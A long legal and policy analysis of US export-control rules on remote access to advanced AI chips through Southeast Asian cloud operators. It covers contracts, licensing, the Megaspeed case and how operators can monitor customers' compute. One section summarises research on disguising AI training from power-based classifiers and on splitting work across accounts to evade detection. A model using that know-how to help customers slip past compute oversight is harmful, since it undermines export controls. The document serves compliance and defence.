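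Suppose customer C drops the robotics company and gives a company in Beijing the use of the same chips, pushing the neocloud's total over the threshold. The neocloud took no part in the change and may not know about it. The definition of an in-country transfer doesn't require the person who changes the use or user to hold the item, so BIS could treat C as the "other party". C's lawyers would answer that C has never held the chips, and that BIS has advised since 2009 that selling computing time is not an export. The preamble doesn't settle the point. The neocloud and C can avoid most of the problem by agreeing that C will take on no covered user without the neocloud's written consent. The neocloud then makes the decision and can apply for any license needed.

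A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling is in a better position. It allocates no chips and signs up no users, so it is hard to argue that it makes the transfer. It does see crates arrive, and it knows how much electricity each tenant draws. Its main exposure is under General Prohibition Ten, an older part of the EAR that forbids anyone to store, service, finance or use an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A landlord that learns that its tenant is supplying a Beijing company without a required license would be storing the chips with that knowledge. It probably has no duty to investigate its tenants' customers before it learns of a violation, but its leases should let it act if it does learn of one.

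A project in Batam, Indonesia, divides these roles among several companies. Firmus, an Australian company, plans to buy 170,000 Nvidia chips and sell cloud services from them, with deliveries from early 2027 to early 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (2026). Another company, DayOne, will house the machines in its data center, according to ServerNews' *Firmus при поддержке NVIDIA развернёт в Индонезии ИИ-кластер из 170 тыс. ускорителей* (2026). If Firmus's customers included covered companies above the threshold, Firmus would be the natural license applicant, since it chooses its customers. Nvidia is more involved than a chipmaker usually is, because it will earn a share of the cloud revenue. It may therefore receive figures on which customers are paying, and those figures could give it knowledge of covered customers.

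The duties are harder to assign to lenders. With an ordinary loan, the neocloud owns the chips and the bank has at most a claim on them. *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026) describes what looks like such a loan, in which Citi, ING and three other banks agreed to lend an Indonesian AI cloud company up to $3.1 billion. In a lease, the neocloud pays to use the chips, but the finance company owns them, even though it has never chosen a cloud customer.

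The words "making the transfer" should protect a finance company while the lease runs. If the neocloud defaults and the finance company sells the chips to another operator, the finance company is making a transfer. General Prohibition Ten also matters to banks because it covers financing. A bank that learns of an unlicensed rental should get legal advice before it pays out the next part of a loan.

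The proposed Remote Access Security Act would make the reseller's position clearer. Either version would let BIS require a license for providing access, so C could need its own license to serve a covered user even if it has never held a chip.

### The license for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if every user of the chips will be Malaysian, and BIS's summary mentions no minimum quantity. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers transfers within the five countries. The neocloud's supplier therefore needs a license for every new batch, and the neocloud would need one to sell its old servers to a local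 competitor.

The requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, provided that the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports to BIS. A US cloud company that wants chips in Malaysia should give its supplier proof of its headquarters early, because the company could lose the exclusion if the supplier doesn't file the report.

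Suppose a US cloud company has a site next door to the neocloud's, and each orders 800 H200s from the same builder to serve the same Japanese bank. The US company's order can go ahead with a report, while the neocloud's has to wait for a license. If both orders were instead for a Shenzhen company that wanted to train a model, both would need a license under § 744.24, because the exclusion for US companies removes only the country license.

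BIS can investigate and penalize a US parent far more easily than a company whose staff and assets are all in Malaysia. A big US company also has a lot to lose if servers disappear from its site. Both are decent reasons to expect less smuggling, but they have little to do with remote access. A Singapore company with a hidden Chinese parent can rent chips at the US company's site as easily as at the neocloud's, and in that case the government depends on § 744.24 and the US company's own checks.

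It is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a foreign neocloud rents its chips to a US company. Morrison Foerster describes the qualifying companies as "ultimate consignees or end users". Suppose a US AI company rents all 800 chips from the neocloud for three years. The company receiving the chips is Malaysian, but their user is arguably American. If a US company qualifies in either role, a neocloud could avoid the license by signing up a US tenant before it orders. BIS's summary suggests the exclusion would not apply, because it refers to semiconductors "destined to" US-headquartered companies, and these chips are going to a Malaysian one. The supplier should ask BIS before it ships.

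The large Indonesian projects do not appear to qualify. Firmus is Australian. Qatar's Ooredoo is the lead investor in an $800 million funding round for Zankore, the borrower in the $3.1 billion loan (Dina, 2026, *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud*). Nvidia, which is American, also invested, but as a minority investor it is not Zankore's ultimate parent.

The country license also affects the value of chips as loan collateral. A finance company that repossesses 2,000 H200s in Malaysia needs only a report to sell them to a US-headquartered buyer, but it needs a license to sell them to anyone else there. Because this leaves fewer potential buyers, lenders may lend less against the chips.

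Operators in the five countries also have reason to care how other operators in their own country behave. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new chip licensing requirements, which would affect every operator there.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented case of chips passing through a long chain, although much of the record consists of allegations. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Thairath Online reports that, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they would have about 2.15 billion TPP, or 179 times the threshold in § 744.24.

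The company is suspected of diverting chips to China, which would have required a license all along. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) mentions a second suspicion, that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere. According to Thairath Online, US rules permitted such rentals at the time.

In October 2025, Senator Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate Megaspeed, relying on a New York Times report (Cotton, 2025). His letter describes chips that passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US restrictions, and a Malaysian data center where US officials found chips still in boxes. Tom's Hardware reports that officials also noticed a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. Neither the boxed chips nor the gap proves diversion.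 Boxed chips are odd because they earn a cloud company nothing, but these may have been waiting for power or racks.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) state that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singapore officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

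On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Anyone supplying them with any item subject to the EAR now needs a license, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister said the country's own investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

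Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that accounted for all 136,000 chips would be strong evidence against diversion, but it wouldn't show who had used them over the internet.

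Megaspeed was added to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. A landlord or reseller that searched the list in December 2025 would not have found Megaspeed there, although Nvidia had already stopped selling to it. Suppliers don't normally publish their "no sell" lists, so an operator should ask a large new customer whether any chip supplier has refused to deal with it.

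### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI startup, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought the chips, in 32 server racks, for about $100 million from Aivres, a US-based server maker partly owned by Inspur. The arrangement appears to have been lawful, since Indosat kept the chips and INF Tech used them remotely.

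The deal would need licenses today. Its 32 racks, with 72 chips each, total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Aivres would need a license to ship them to Indonesia regardless of the tenant, and would also need one under § 744.24 if it knew about INF Tech. If the racks were already installed, Indosat would need a license before giving INF Tech access. If the service was already running when the rule came out, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to get that license.

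In June 2025 the same newspaper described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers. Their employer had reportedly registered a Malaysian company with local directors, owned through an offshore holding company. If each server held eight H100s, the rental came to about 38 million TPP. The ultimate-parent test would lead an operator through the holding company to the employer, but a check of the directors' passports alone would show only three Malaysians. Carrying the data by hand also avoids a huge upload from China that an operator might notice.

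The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that much bigger companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training models in Southeast Asian data centers. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting computing power equal to that of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

### What a contract can do

The neocloud can't see customer C's users, so it has to get the information and the control it needs through its contract with C.

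The most useful contract term requires C to name each user, its headquarters, its ultimate parent and the number of chips it can use, before access begins. If C fears that the neocloud will steal its customers, an outside law firm can hold the names and report only the findings, as with the Cayman Islands company earlier. The law can be a bigger obstacle. Parker Poe (2026) warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining some ownership data. A contract can't override either law, so if C can't lawfully identify a user's owners, the neocloud should treat that user as unresolved.

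A complete ban on resale would end C's business. The neocloud can instead allow C to resell but forbid C's users from reselling, which leaves only one reseller between the neocloud and the users. The ban should also cover work done on another company's behalf, because a contractor could truthfully say that such work is not resale.

An audit right lets the neocloud or an independent firm check C's statements against C's own records. One useful check is to compare C's invoices with the neocloud's usage logs. If the neocloud supplied 500 chips in March and C's invoices account for only 420, C has to explain who used the other 80. An audit won't catch a front company that pays its bills on time, and it only shows who used the chips last quarter.

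The neocloud also needs the right to suspend service on reasonable suspicion. If it can only switch off all 500 chips at once, managers would hesitate to use that right because doing so would also cut off C's innocent users. C should therefore have to keep each user on separate machines or in a separate account that the neocloud can close.

Finally, C can promise to put the same terms in its own contracts. BIS already uses this method for some chip sales to China, where exporters must require recipients to screen their own customers and remote users (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The 2024 identification proposal would have made US providers police foreign resellers in a similar way. The terms become harder to enforce with each additional reseller, because the neocloud has no contract with the reseller below C and may have to rely on C to sue. A clause that lets the neocloud enforce the terms directly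 helps if courts in that reseller's country will honor it.

The neocloud's suppliers will want similar promises from it. The neocloud should be careful about guaranteeing that no covered company will ever have access, because it can't verify that. It can keep a promise to follow a stated procedure and report what it finds.

None of these terms changes who has the license duty. If the neocloud knowingly makes a transfer without a required license, it can claim money from C under C's promise to cover its losses, but that promise is not a defense against BIS.

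### Customer C under three contracts

Suppose again that customer B's computing is exempt and customer A's 600 chips count. On the combined reading, that leaves room for 157 more H200s for covered customers. Customer C rents 500.

Under the first contract, C doesn't have to disclose anything, and its refusal to name its users when asked is a red flag. The neocloud can't tell how many of the 500 chips serve covered companies, so the cautious approach is to count them all, which puts the total well over the threshold. Applying for a license would be difficult, since the neocloud couldn't tell BIS who the users are. It can end the contract or cut C to 19 eight-chip servers (152 chips), which would keep the total under the threshold even if all of C's users were Chinese. The rules on military intelligence and weapons would still apply to the smaller rental.

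The second contract requires C's director to certify that none of C's users is headquartered in a covered country or has an ultimate parent there. This is weaker evidence than customer A's certificate, which was itself misleading, because A's director knew who owned A, while C may know its users only by an email address and a bank card. BIS would ask why the neocloud accepted another certificate when A's had just proved misleading. The neocloud should limit C to 152 chips until an outside firm has checked the users against company registries. If C refuses the check, the neocloud is in the same position as under the first contract.

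The third contract gives the neocloud full disclosure and an audit right. C hands over its user list, and the neocloud checks the companies' registry extracts and compares C's invoices with its own logs. The results are:

| C's users | H200s | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven companies from outside the covered countries | 300 | Not covered |
| A Singapore subsidiary of the Hangzhou group that controls A | 90 | Covered |
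| A Shenzhen game studio | 60 | Covered |
| A Dubai reseller that does not name its users | 50 | Unresolved |

The two covered users have 150 chips. Adding A's 600 makes 750 chips and 11.87 million TPP, just under the threshold. Adding the Dubai reseller's 50 makes 800 chips and 12.67 million TPP, which is over it. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the Hangzhou group is also under it, with 690 chips through A and C together.

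Full disclosure has therefore saved most of C's business, but the neocloud can no longer say it didn't know about the Dubai reseller and now has to act. It tells C to suspend those 50 chips until the reseller identifies its users, and it adds a clause that limits C's covered users to 150 chips in total. One more eight-chip server for any covered user would bring the count to 758 chips and cross the threshold.

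## Checking customers after the service starts

The review of customer C left the Malaysian neocloud just under the threshold, but checks at sign-up won't keep it there, because a later change in how installed chips are used can itself require a license. A customer that passed every check in January may have a new owner, twice as many chips, or a different kind of work by June.

This duty has been in force since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security names no monitoring method in its summary of the rule, so operators have to choose their own. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) suggests that cloud companies preparing for that bill, which is not yet law, consider screening by location and network address, managing user accounts more closely and keeping audit logs. Those steps would also help under § 744.24,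 although none measures how much computing a customer can use.

### What should reopen a customer's file

| Event | How the operator finds out | What it rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, share sale or new controlling shareholder | Notice from the customer, registry alerts, news searches | Headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Customer wants more chips | Request for a higher account limit | Computing supplied to the customer's group and to all covered customers |
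| Customer starts reselling, or a reseller adds a user | Request for consent, invoices, unfamiliar logins | The new user's ownership |
| Recommender customer starts training other models | Notice from the customer, changed power and traffic | The exemption |
| A different company pays, or logins move to a covered country | Billing system, access logs | The red flag, as at sign-up |
| Operator connects two of its own sites | Its engineers' change request | Whether the sites are now linked |
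| US government changes the arms-embargo list | Federal Register | Every customer with a parent in that country |

The last two events are easy to miss because the customer does nothing to cause them. Network engineers may connect two sites to balance the load without knowing that this could combine the sites' totals, so compliance staff should approve such projects. If the US government added a country to Country Group D:5, every company headquartered there would become a covered customer at once. An operator that can search its ownership charts by country could find those customers in minutes.

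The operator relies on the customer to report most of the other events. A scheduled review, perhaps every three months for covered customers and yearly for the rest, would catch some that the customer didn't report.

### What an operator can see

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed this kind of checking for AI safety before BIS applied export controls to cloud computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommends that the US government require cloud companies to check customers that rent enough computing to build the most advanced models. The government would adjust this threshold over time, and the companies would keep records and report high-risk customers.

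In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) examined what a provider could check without reading its customers' code or data. They interviewed six providers and found that many already collect useful measurements to bill customers and improve their services. They divide the checks into compute accounting, which estimates how much computing a customer uses, and workload classification, which identifies what kind of work it is. Under § 744.24, an operator needs compute accounting for every covered customer and workload classification mainly for customers that claim the recommender exemption.

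| What the operator observes | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | What the customer did with it |
| Size and layout of the cluster | Whether the chips could work on one large job | Whether they did |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers share a job, and sometimes what kind of job | Which model, and for whom |
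| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | The purpose of the work |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the chips are serving outside users | What those users ask for |
| Payments | Who pays | Who benefits |
| Login location | Where a connection appears to come from | Where the user is and who employs them |

A customer can't easily falsify the number of chips it has, because the operator assigns them. Customers can change their power and traffic patterns, but Heim and colleagues expect this to make their work slower or more expensive. Login locations are the easiest to fake.

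How much an operator can see also depends on the service. On a dedicated ("bare metal") machine, the customer controls all the software, including the operating system. The operator still controls the network and can measure the machine's power use from outside, but readings from inside the chips are hard to get. Any program that collected them would run on the customer's system, where the customer could switch it off or falsify its readings.

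With virtual machines, the operator runs the software that divides a physical server into several virtual ones, so the operator can meter and stop each one. The operator could also see more of what the hardware is doing, but operators often give a virtual machine direct control of its AI chips for speed. The customer's own driver then reads the chips' counters, and the operator sees little more than it would on bare metal.

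In a managed model service, the operator runs the training or serving software. It knows whether a job is training a model or only running one, and for how long, so it has little need to infer this from power readings. It may still not know whom the model is for. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act excludes managed platforms, so it would let BIS require licenses only for remote access to the kinds of service where operators see the least of what customers do.

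### Telling training from other work

Some simple tests for detecting training don't work. One is to treat high-precision arithmetic as a sign of training rather than inference (running a finished model). Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this unreliable because developers have trained large models at low precision. Another test compares how much a chip calculates with how much data it moves to and from memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried this on an H100 with 286 non-training setups, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

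Rahman and Tajdari had more success by tracking how measurements changed over time. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, then trained a classifier on these measurements. It distinguished training from the other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they tested it on a chip model absent from its training data, accuracy was at least 99.4%.

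Researchers spent five rounds trying to disguise AI training and retraining a classifier to detect it. Excluding attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier, it classified an average of 95% of workloads correctly when the disguise was new to it. Its average accuracy was 87% and 43% against two kinds of attack that used that knowledge.

Their system would produce too many false alarms for a cloud operator to act on each one. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If the neocloud classified each of customer B's 400 chips every 30 seconds, and none of them was training, that rate would give about 35,000 false alarms a day. Raising the classifier's threshold or acting only on patterns that last for hours would reduce the number. The tests were also limited to at most eight chips at a time, and they left out predictive analytics and systems that serve many users at once,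 both close to what an online retailer runs.

The readings also have to be genuine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the chip's own reports by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking ten million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief drop in power draw when the chip updates the model's weights.

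Both papers are partly about a regulator checking a data center that might cheat. The physical method is more practical for a neocloud checking its tenants than for a regulator, because the neocloud owns the machines and can install probes at any time. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, a plug-in card with its own power cable. The server version of the H200 sits on a shared board, so the neocloud would have to find another place to measure and show that the method still worked there.

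A bigger problem is that the recommender exemption covers some training. A retailer has to train its recommender system, often every day, so even a perfect training detector would keep flagging exempt work. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a better starting point, which is to ask customers to declare their work and then check it against the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns how the declared work affects the chip's supply current and then scores how unusual each new five-second recording is. The detector does not learn from examples of training, and the paper compares it with a classifier that does.

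For customer B, the neocloud could treat B's usual mix of product ranking and retraining the ranking model as the declared work. An alert would then mean only that something had changed, and the neocloud would have to ask B what.

### Keeping a running total

The running total is easier to measure, since the operator already knows how many chips each account can use:

Running total = sum, over all covered customers, of (chips the account can start × TPP per chip)

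The neocloud calculates this for each site or group of linked sites. It counts unresolved customers as covered, and lists exempt recommender chips on a separate line in case BIS decides they count. It also keeps a total for each corporate group, because the threshold may apply to each customer separately. Chip-hours don't affect either total, but the neocloud needs them to check resellers' invoices and to see how much work a customer has done over time.

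The neocloud might set these alert levels:

| Running total | H200s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9.6 million | 606 or fewer | Sales staff can approve increases |
| 9.6 to 11.4 million | 607 to 720 | Compliance staff approve each increase, and managers decide whether to apply for a license |
| 11.4 to 12 million | 721 to 757 | No increases for covered customers, and exempt customers reconfirm their work |
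| Above 12 million | 758 or more | Without a license, the system refuses new access, and staff suspend any excess already in use and call a lawyer |

These levels are 80%, 95% and 100% of the threshold, which suits an operator that adds eight chips at a time. An operator with GB200 racks would go from 72% to 96% by adding its fourth rack, so it would have to start planning when it has three.

The system has to check the total before it gives a customer access. A monthly report might show that the neocloud crossed the threshold three weeks earlier, but by then the transfer would already have happened.

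### When customer B's work changes

The neocloud already has 750 H200s serving covered customers, which puts its running total in the third band. Customer B has 50 eight-chip servers, all exempt so far.

B's power use normally rises and falls with shopper traffic, with a peak in the evening and two hours of retraining at night. One week, six of its servers start drawing almost constant power day and night. They exchange large amounts of data with each other but send almost nothing to the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists similar features as signs of large-scale training. But B could just be training a bigger recommender system, so the neocloud asks B what the servers are doing.

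Suppose B says it is building a new ranking model. The neocloud asks for a short description of the model, its data and its output, and an engineer checks whether the description fits the number of chips and the length of the run. If it does, the work remains exempt and the neocloud updates its record of B's normal pattern.

If B instead says that it is training a language model to answer shoppers' questions, those 48 chips are no longer used only for recommendations. The effect depends on the two unsettled questions about the threshold and the exemption:

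| | Only the 48 chips count | All 400 of B's chips count |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold applies to each customer | 0.76 million, no license | 6.33 million, no license |
| Threshold applies to all covered customers together | 12.63 million, license needed | 18.21 million, license needed |

The neocloud is using the combined total, so it suspends the six servers while it decides what to do. It could apply for a license, or make room by taking chips away from other covered customers. Taking away five servers would leave 758 chips, one over the limit, so it would have to take away six. Even that would work only if B's other 352 chips kept their exemption.

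The neocloud probably didn't know about the change when the work began, but its position would be weaker if the alert had gone unread for a month. The neocloud could have prevented the problem by giving B two accounts, one for recommender work and another with a limit of zero chips. B would then have had to request chips on the second account before training anything else. This would keep an engineer from starting other training by accident, though it wouldn't stop B from using the first account dishonestly.

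### How customers might evade monitoring

Disguising training as inference doesn't help a covered customer under § 744.24, because both count toward the threshold. A customer gains more by passing off other work as recommendation. That disguise may be harder to detect than those in the research, since real recommender systems also need training. All the AI workloads Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were language models, so their results don't show whether power readings could distinguish recommender training from language-model training.

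The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A company that badly wanted a particular model might accept that. The hardest disguise to detect mixed inference with small updates to a limited part of the model. A classifier trained on the other disguises detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

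A customer can also divide its work among several accounts. Scher and Thiergart advise assuming that a cloud company's customers might all be working together, either at the same time or in turn. If they work at the same time, their chips have to exchange data, so heavy traffic between two supposedly unrelated customers is a warning sign. If they take turns, the only sign might be that one account stops shortly before another starts.

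An operator can't see work that a customer has placed with a competitor. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange limited information while protecting privacy, but warn this could raise antitrust problems. Until operators have such a system, a group that rents 700 H200s from each of three companies will look like a small customer to each.

### Confidentiality, encryption and data-protection law

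Customers have good reason to object to this monitoring. A rise in power use could reveal that a company is training a new model months before announcing it, and the neocloud may also serve that company's competitors. Rahman and Tajdari answer that their measurements don't include a customer's data, code or model weights. This defense is reasonable for one reading per second but weaker for ten million, because researchers have used detailed physical measurements to recover the design and weights of neural networks, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. An operator that uses a current probe should keep the result and delete the recording, and its contract should forbid any other use.

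Encryption prevents the operator from reading a customer's files, but it doesn't hide how many chips the customer has or how much power they draw. The operator can therefore keep a running total without the customer's encryption keys. An American chip designer might also need an export license to give its keys to the Malaysian neocloud. According to Latham & Watkins, the EAR don't treat it as an export when a company stores controlled technology abroad under qualifying end-to-end encryption, outside the embargoed countries. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the means to read it.

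Some chips also support confidential computing, which hides code and data from the operator while the chip is working on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can use it to prove specific facts about their work. For example, B could prove that its servers run only a program that an outside auditor has inspected and found to be a recommender system. The proof would depend on the auditor's judgment, since the chip can confirm which program is running but not what the program is for.

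Data-protection law mostly affects records about people. Chip counts and power readings for a company usually aren't personal data, but names, login times and network addresses often are. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns providers against using personal data for new purposes without a solid legal basis. US export rules may not provide that basis in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation accepts a legal obligation only if it comes from EU or member-state law. An operator serving European customers would probably have to rely on its own legitimate interests and show that it collects no more than it needs. It could, for instance, keep the country of each login for longer than the full network address.

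Customers may instead offer to certify their own work. As with ownership, a signed certificate isn't enough on its own, but it gives the neocloud a specific claim to compare with B's power use and network traffic.

Monitoring only totals is a better compromise for most customers. Customer A's 600 chips count toward the threshold regardless of how A uses them, so the neocloud doesn't need to classify A's work for § 744.24, although it can't ignore signs of military or weapons use. Customers from outside the covered countries don't add to the total unless they are working for a covered company. Only B wants its chips excluded because of how it uses them, so the neocloud can fairly ask B for evidence. If B considers that too intrusive, the neocloud can count all 400 of B's chips and apply for a license.

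## Applying for a license for each customer

Suppose customer A asks the Malaysian neocloud for 200 more H200s. The neocloud has 500 idle chips, so it doesn't need to buy any. But A alone would then have 800 chips and 12.67 million TPP, which is over the threshold on either reading of § 744.24. Since 19 November 2026, the neocloud has needed a license before it can agree to a request like this. The Remote Access Security Act is still a bill, so it doesn't yet require another application.

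### What goes into the application

The neocloud applies for the license because it would be putting the chips to a new use. If it had to buy chips for A, its supplier would need a license to ship them, and the neocloud would have to give the supplier much of the same information.

Applicants file through SNAP-R, the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A foreign company can apply for reexports and in-country transfers, though many hire an American law firm to do it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the standard form takes 29.7 minutes. That may be about right for filling in the form, but collecting the evidence takes much longer, and an operator needs to trace its customers' owners before it applies.

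| Subject | What the neocloud tells BIS about customer A |
|---|---|
| Chips | Model, classification number, quantity, and TPP per chip and in total |
| Site | Both addresses, the link between them, who owns the building and who runs the machines |
| Customer | Legal name, registration number, headquarters, and where its users work |
| Parent | The ownership chart up to the Hangzhou group, with the voting agreement |
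| Use | What A will train or run, for whom, and for how long |
| Other covered customers | Customer C's 150 chips, in case BIS combines all covered customers |

The recipient of goods uses BIS's form BIS-711 to state what it will do with them. A rental doesn't fit the form neatly, because the neocloud keeps the chips and A uses them. The neocloud can describe its own role and attach the contract, the ownership documents, a signed statement from A and a plan for monitoring A's use. The November 2026 rule amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the special requirements for particular kinds of application, so the neocloud should check that part before filing.

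A's file needs a correction first, because its director's certificate wrongly described the Hangzhou group, A's parent, as a minority investor. If the neocloud sent BIS that certificate without comment, it could be making a misleading statement, which is itself a violation. It should get a corrected certificate and tell BIS about the old one. Reviewers may well ask how the director made the mistake.

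### How the government decides

BIS reviews § 744.24 applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. Many other chip applications start with a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome.

The difference produces odd results for the Hangzhou group. Under the January 2026 policy, an American exporter that wants to ship H200s to the group in China can get case-by-case review if it supplies certain certifications. A dealer that wants to deliver a single H200 to customer A's own server room in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, because A is a Chinese group's subsidiary outside China. But the neocloud gets case-by-case review when it applies to rent 800 of the same chips to A.

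BIS doesn't decide alone. Congress's audit office, GAO, lists Defense, Energy and State as the other departments that help review applications. Executive Order 12981 sets the timetable, which Congress wrote into law in 2018:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS makes its initial review and refers the application to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
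| If they disagree, the Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| A department appeals to a cabinet-level board | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| BIS resolves the application or refers it to the president | | 90 |

The 90-day clock stops in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. If the neocloud needs three weeks to get a shareholder register from the Cayman Islands, those weeks don't count. BIS can also send someone to check the site before it decides, although it made only 54 such checks in fiscal year 2025. The neocloud doesn't get a license automatically if the 90 days run out. If BIS plans to refuse, it normally tells the applicant in advance and gives it 20 days to respond.

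A license usually comes with conditions. For A, BIS might cap the rental at 800 chips, limit access to named users, forbid resale, and require usage reports and notice of any change in ownership. Some conditions have little to do with the customer. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* describes licenses for chip shipments to the Gulf that required dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each one separately.

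### One license or several

BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't settle whether one license can cover several customers. The structure of § 744.24 supports allowing this, since the control applies to chips in a data center, not to a customer's account. BIS's standard form also has an appendix for additional end users. But a license authorizes only the transaction described in the application, so adding a covered customer a month later would probably require a new license.

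The neocloud should describe its two linked sites in one application. An operator above the threshold at two unlinked sites could ask BIS to consider them together, but a problem at one site might then delay approval for the other.

Grouping customers carries a similar risk, because a question about one customer can delay the whole application. If each customer has a 2% chance of raising a question that takes months to answer, an application that lists five customers has a 90% chance of avoiding one. With 50 customers the chance falls to 36%, and with 500 it is practically zero. An operator would do better to group its simplest cases and file separately for any customer with a complicated parent company.

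It is also unclear whether computing that BIS has licensed still counts toward the threshold. If it doesn't, an operator could get licenses for its largest covered customers and keep the rest below 12 million TPP. That would help the neocloud, where A has most of the covered chips. It would help less for a company with 500 covered customers that each rent one eight-chip H200 server. If BIS counts customers together, only 94 of them could stay unlicensed, and the company would need licenses for the other 406. If BIS counts each customer separately, none needs a license.

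Until BIS answers these questions, an operator should budget for one application per customer and ask the agency whether it will accept groups.

### How long BIS takes

The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal year 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, approved 85% of them and took 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

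A July letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website uses the 2023 figure to show that reviews have slowed sharply. BIS instead compares 2025 with 2024, when the average review already took 60 days. Both comparisons are fair, and together they suggest that most of the increase in the average came before the current administration took office.

The average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one that has waited a year doesn't affect it until BIS decides. A backlog can therefore grow while the average barely changes, and BIS's report doesn't give the number of applications still waiting. A proposed amendment from June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require quarterly reports on license processing.

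Surveys of exporters suggest that difficult cases take much longer than 62 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, surveyed US technology exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 usable responses. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents said reviews averaged more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for the 20 firms that named China as a main market and 135 days for the seven that didn't. The US-China Business Council also received responses from 31 companies in a July survey, presented in Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). China Daily's *License delays taking toll on US companies* (2026) reports that 31% of those companies had licenses pending for one to two years.

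Neither survey is a good sample of BIS's work. CSIS recruited respondents through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. Most respondents were large firms with full-time compliance staff, so a small neocloud might do worse. Still, § 744.24 applications concern advanced chips and mostly Chinese customers, so they resemble the slow cases in these surveys more than the average BIS application.

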